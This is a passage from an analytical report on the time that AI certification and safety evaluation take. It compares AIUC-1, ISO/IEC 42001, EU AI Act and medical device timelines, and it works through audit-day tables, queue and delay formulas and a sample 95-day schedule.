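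Embedded evaluators have more time. If Transluce starts on 7 December, its six weeks will contain 28 working days, excluding Christmas Day and New Year's Day, compared with the Code's 20. Apollo's four months are long enough for the "months (at least)" of AAL-2. Neither has to fit its work into the last days before a launch, and both can study how a model behaves during development. But Transluce still has a six-week deadline, and it has already agreed with OpenAI to plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

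The public may not get the results any sooner. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication, and the principles it issued in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable if the report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard that hasn't been fixed yet. Transluce also can't publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, so it would report any serious problem with that model to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would get the full findings, but outsiders would have to rely on it to act.

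## How long the process takes and why

Developers planning a product launch around a certificate have few published durations to use, and most come from companies that sell part of the service. For AIUC-1, the audit firm Schellman and the consultancy CompliancePoint each give a range in weeks. *Framework · AIUC*, from another consultancy, The Trust Architects, gives a longer range. *Understanding the ISO 42001 Process, Timeline, and Key Steps to Certification* (2025), from the compliance software seller Hicomply, covers management-system certificates. The best record of actual delays is for medical devices, in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys notified bodies for the European Commission.

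| Scheme | Count starts | Count ends | Figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Gap assessment | Full audit | 4–8 weeks for most organisations | Schellman, April 2026 |
| AIUC-1 | Not given | Certification | 5–10 weeks with AI governance already in place | CompliancePoint, undated |
| AIUC-1 | Kickoff with the consultancy | First audit complete | 60–90 days for most; 4–6 months for larger programmes | The Trust Architects, undated |
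| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not given with the figure | Certification | 3–9 months | Hicomply, November 2025 |
| CAICT safety round | First test | Last test | Two months | ChinAI, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, notified body | – | – | Unpublished; at least 3 working days on the technical file | BSI, October 2025 |
| LNE process certificate | – | – | None on its certification page | LNE, undated |
| TTA's CAT certificate | – | – | None found | – |
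| Medical device, quality system only | Signed contract | Certificate | 13–18 months at 62% of notified bodies | Austrian National Public Health Institute, February 2026 |
| Medical device, quality system and product | Signed contract | Certificate | 13–18 months at 51% of notified bodies; 19–24 months at 31% | Austrian National Public Health Institute, February 2026 |

The AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 figures are company claims. Schellman and CompliancePoint don't say how many projects their figures are based on. The Trust Architects name one customer, a fintech company that took 90 days, which is the top of the range they give for most clients. The lack of a figure for the EU AI Act is less surprising, since its high-risk rules don't apply yet.

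### When the clock starts

The AIUC-1 ranges conflict less than they seem to, partly because the firms start counting at different points. Schellman counts from the gap assessment, which comes after scoping. The Trust Architects count from the day a client starts work with them. Their plan allows 30 days to close gaps and sign policies, puts the choice of auditor at around day 60, and finishes the audit by day 90, so the auditor would be involved only in the last month. CompliancePoint's range is conditional, so a start-up with no incident plan and no logs shouldn't plan on five weeks.

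The same thing happens on a larger scale with medical devices. *EU Commission Publishes Second Survey Results Medical Device Availability* (Cernescu and Loh, 2025) reports that manufacturers generally take 6 to 12 months to prepare an application. Signing a contract then takes less than two months in 65% of cases, and the count in the table begins only after that. If a manufacturer spent 12 months preparing, two agreeing a contract and 18 under assessment, it would say that certification took 32 months, while its notified body would report 18.

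Measuring the process from the date the file is complete makes the evaluator look faster, because it leaves out the weeks the developer spent finding missing documents. The evaluator usually decides when a file is complete, so it can also shorten its reported time by delaying acceptance. Measuring from the first test also leaves out the time spent waiting in the queue and arranging access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) shows how far a count can drift from the calendar even when the law defines it. From 25 February 2027, it sets maximum times for notified bodies that assess medical devices:

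- 30 days from the complete application to the signed contract
- 120 days for auditing the quality system
- 90 days for examining the product, normally in parallel with the audit
- 20 days for the decision and the certificate

When the audit and the product examination run in parallel, the process can take at most 170 days, not counting pauses. The clock stops when the body asks the manufacturer for something and normally restarts the day after the answer arrives. The body can stop it once before the contract, four times during the audit and once before it issues the certificate. If each of those six pauses lasted 30 days, the manufacturer would wait up to 350 days. Each additional site that the body audits in person allows two more pauses, so two extra sites could bring the wait to 470 days.

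The 120 days can also exclude time spent waiting for the audit to start, because they run from the first audit activity. By default, the audit begins the day after the contract, but the parties can agree on a later date. A busy notified body could therefore have a six-month waiting list and still meet every deadline.

None of this applies to assessments under the AI Act's own procedure. But the regulation requires notified bodies to publish yearly reports on how long their assessments took and what they cost, a rule that AI schemes could usefully copy. The first reports are due by 30 April 2028.

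### How many days the assessors work

Working time is the hours or days that people actually spend on an assessment, and elapsed time is what the developer sees on the calendar. The clearest rules on working time are for management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify them, has an annex on audit time, which ISO made binding in the final draft, and another annex with worked examples. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the standard, but Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives a free table of auditor days, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. These are some of its rows:

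| AI headcount | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

Audit time grows more slowly than headcount. A developer with 150 people working on AI needs 9 auditor days, about two and a half times as many as a developer with ten. Taking on several roles nearly doubles that time at either size.

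Certifiers then adjust the result. Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, adds or subtracts percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, high-risk uses and arrangements with third parties. Part of the time goes on an early visit to plan the main audit. This visit usually lasts two days, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts each yearly follow-up at a third of the original audit time, or from two days to more than five.

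The auditor's work takes up only a small share of the project. Hicomply's shortest estimate is three months, or about 65 working days, and a small developer needs an auditor for 3.5 of them, about 5%. Over nine months, its longest estimate, 17.5 auditor days come to about 9%. These percentages are rough because the figures come from different companies, but no plausible correction would raise either above 50%.

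### What adds days at BSI

BSI doesn't publish a table like Sensiba's for the AI Act, but its tariff lists what it considers when it sets the number of days. For the quality system there are eleven factors:

| Group | Factors on BSI's list |
|---|---|
| The organisation | Number of staff; number of sites; maturity of the quality system |
| Its AI | Number of AI systems; number with a high-risk or sensitive purpose; complexity of the scope |
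| Its arrangements | Agreements with third parties; number of controls it has adopted |
| Its certificates | ISO/IEC 42001; a BSI quality certificate for its sector; a certificate for a harmonised standard |

The last group presumably shortens the work, because an assessor can rely partly on a colleague's earlier checks. Most of the others lengthen it. A second development site, for example, means more staff to interview, and its engineers may follow a different procedure from the one in the manual.

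BSI considers fewer factors for the technical file: how complete and well written it is, how much extra evidence BSI has to request, whether the system has several purposes, and whether it combines several AI techniques. The stadium system that recognises banned supporters would need more days if it also used a language model to write incident reports, because the assessor would have to examine a second set of training data and different measures of accuracy, possibly with help from another specialist.

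Only two of those four factors concern the AI itself, and the developer can influence the other two without changing any code. BSI doesn't give a number of days for any factor, but a developer could ask BSI which ones raised the estimate.

### Thirteen months for a medical device

All 53 European notified bodies for medical devices and diagnostics answered the Austrian institute's latest survey, which has data up to 28 February 2026. Of these, 52 handle medical devices, and those that had issued certificates reported how long a new one takes after the contract:

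| Contract to certificate | Quality system only (47 bodies) | Quality system and product (39 bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

About 41% of notified bodies need more than 18 months when they assess both the quality system and the product, compared with 6% when they assess the quality system alone. These percentages count each body equally, whether it has issued five certificates or a thousand. Many of the answers are probably estimates. In the round with data to the end of 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that only 17 of the 53 bodies had a system that could report how long certification takes.

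Many files arrive incomplete. Only 14 of the 52 bodies considered more than half of their submissions complete on arrival, before any review of the content, compared with 19 of 50 in June 2025, so the problem seems to be getting worse. Fifteen of the 52 put the share below a quarter. The bodies answered in ranges, so there is no overall percentage of incomplete applications.

An incomplete file usually delays certification rather than preventing it. Notified bodies had refused 989 of 31,902 applications, about 3%, and a common reason was that the device fell outside what the body could assess. Only 30 of the reasons they gave were shortages of their own staff.

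In the earlier survey round, with data to June 2025, notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that, on average, manufacturers spent 56% of the time revising documents and the bodies spent 44% checking them. In a 15-month assessment, that would be about eight and a half months with the manufacturer. The bodies have an obvious interest in attributing most of the time to manufacturers, and the survey didn't put the question to manufacturers. Even so, nine of the 46 bodies said they held the file for longer than the manufacturer did.

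Manufacturers also delay the process by postponing their submissions. By the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies had clients who asked to submit their technical files late, and 20 of those 48 said this happened with more than half of the files. All but two said it affected their schedules. When a file is late, the assessor can't always fill the week set aside for it at short notice, and the file then needs another week later, when other clients are waiting.

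### How much of this applies to AI

The parts of the record about paperwork should apply most closely to AI certification. A notified body under the AI Act also examines a quality system and a technical file, and early applicants and assessors will both be new to the requirements. Developers who have never written a technical file will probably submit an incomplete one.

The total of 13 to 18 months is a much weaker guide. Medical devices need clinical evidence, which most AI systems don't. Many manufacturers are also moving older certificates to newer rules, and 22 of the 52 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with such certificates had finished. That leaves assessors with less time for new applications. Under the AI Act, few kinds of stand-alone system go to a notified body, so queues could be shorter, unless very few bodies are designated.

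AIUC-1 is even less like medical certification, because a developer that finds the process too slow can stop. The sellers' estimates of weeks are therefore believable for a prepared company, even though medical certification takes much longer. A process as slow as the medical one would also suit AI badly, because a developer that replaces its model every four months would go through three or four versions before the certificate arrived.

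### Where the time goes

An incomplete file stops whatever depends on the missing part, and the assessor turns to another client. When the answer arrives, it has to wait until the assessor is free again. Each round of questions repeats this:

delay = rounds × (time to reply + wait for the assessor + time to read the reply)

If each round of questions takes ten working days for a reply, four days of waiting and half a day of reading, three rounds cause a delay of 43.5 working days, or almost nine weeks. The assessor works for a day and a half of that time. Sending all the questions at once would cut the delay to about three weeks, though assessors think of some questions only after reading an earlier answer.

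Covering more sites or AI techniques adds working time, and scheduling that work adds elapsed time. Two extra days of interviews at a second office require the auditor, the local engineers and the system's owner to be free on the same two days. A specialist who is needed for only half a day adds two weeks to the process if they aren't available sooner.

The evaluator's queue can be longer than the assessment itself. A rough estimate of the wait is:

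wait = assessments ahead ÷ assessments finished per month

An evaluator that finishes four evaluations a month and has twelve waiting will start on a new developer's model in about three months, even if that evaluation takes only a week. Developers rarely see the evaluator's completion rate or queue length, but they can ask for both before they sign.

Testing in batches replaces the queue with a fixed date, which makes the end easier to predict. CAICT's 2026 entrants, for example, knew that testing would fall within two months. But a developer that misses registration by a day has to wait a full interval for the next batch. Developers who became ready at random times would wait six months on average if a scheme ran one batch a year, and about six weeks if it ran one every quarter.

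Setting up access often takes little engineering but requires many approvals. The Italian property site that spent under two hours configuring its AIUC-1 tests could still have lost three weeks if its lawyers had disputed the confidentiality agreement. Greater access involves more people who can refuse it, such as the security team, the supplier of the underlying model and whoever is responsible for customer data. Most of this work doesn't depend on the technical file, so the developer can start it early.

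Human grading is slow mainly because the graders have other jobs. In the earlier example, four people graded 1,000 medical answers in seven working days, at six hours a day. Four hospital doctors who can spare only one hour a day would need 42 working days, or more than eight weeks, to grade the same answers.

If the evaluation finds a problem, the developer needs time to find the cause, fix it and have the model tested again, and sometimes has to wait in the queue a second time. A fix that requires retraining the model may take weeks. Most developers should expect at least one problem, and they can reserve a retest date when they book the first test.

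A model change during testing is worse than an ordinary delay because it can invalidate work already done. If the developer's supplier updates the model on the eighth day of a ten-day test, the evaluator may have to start again. Unless the developer can freeze the version, this risk grows with the length of the test. If updates arrive at random, once every 60 working days on average, the chance of at least one update is about 8% during a five-day test and 28% during a 20-day test.

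### A worked schedule

The schedule below is for a company seeking a certificate for its refund agent. All durations are in working days and are assumptions that don't come from any scheme. The company sends a short application on day 10, while it is still preparing its file, and the evaluator won't start testing until the company has answered its questions about the file.

| Step | Evaluator's work | Elapsed time | From day to day | Can it overlap? |
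|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the file | 0 | 30 | 0–30 | Yes, with the queue and set-up |
| Queue | 0 | 25 | 10–35 | Yes, with preparation |
| Access and security set-up | 1 | 10 | 20–30 | Yes, with preparation and the queue |
| Checking the file | 3 | 5 | 35–40 | No |
| Two rounds of questions | 1 | 20 | 40–60 | With testing, if the scheme allows it |
| Testing and grading | 5 | 10 | 60–70 | With the questions, if the scheme allows it |
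| Expert review | 1 | 5 | 70–75 | No |
| Repair (10 days) and retest (5 days) | 2 | 15 | 75–90 | Repairs can start when the first failure appears |
| Decision | 0.5 | 5 | 90–95 | No |

The steps add up to 125 working days, but some overlap, so the process takes 95 working days, or 19 weeks. The evaluator works on the case for 13.5 of those days.

The total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Here that chain runs from the first ten days of preparation through the queue, the file check, the questions, testing, review, repair and decision. Access set-up is not part of the chain, so the company could take five days longer over it and still be ready when its slot opens on day 35.

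The project's duration depends on when counting starts. It took 19 weeks from the start of preparation, 17 from the application, 12 from the opening of the slot and seven from the completed file. The tests took two weeks. A seller could accurately advertise seven weeks, but a customer who planned a launch around that figure could be three months late.

Now compare some ways to speed it up:

| Change | Total | Days saved |
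|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | – |
| Halve the first test, from 10 days to 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Let testing run during the questions | 85 | 10 |
| Submit a complete file after 10 extra days of preparation | 80 | 15 |
| Pass without needing a repair | 80 | 15 |
| Submit a complete file with no extra preparation | 75 | 20 |

Submitting a complete file saves four times as much time as halving the test. This comparison leaves out the extra work of preparing the file, but the first five extra days don't delay the process here because the company would otherwise spend them waiting for its slot. The advantage would disappear only if the company spent 25 extra days on the file. If it knows it needs ten, it should request a slot on day 40 from the start, since an evaluator may not hold the earlier one for a company that isn't ready.

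The longer the test, the closer the time saved by halving it comes to the time saved by submitting a complete file. Halving a test of 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example for frontier models, would save ten days. Halving a 40-day test, which is plausible when busy doctors do the grading, would save 20, as much as a complete file. If the evaluator can run the test while its questions are being answered, halving the ten-day test saves no time, because the evaluator still has to wait for the answers.

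An evaluator that halved its work for every client would shorten both the test and the queue. If the queue fell from 25 days to 12, this company's slot would open on day 22, but its file wouldn't be ready until day 30. The company would save five days from the shorter queue and five from the faster test, and would still have to answer two rounds of questions.
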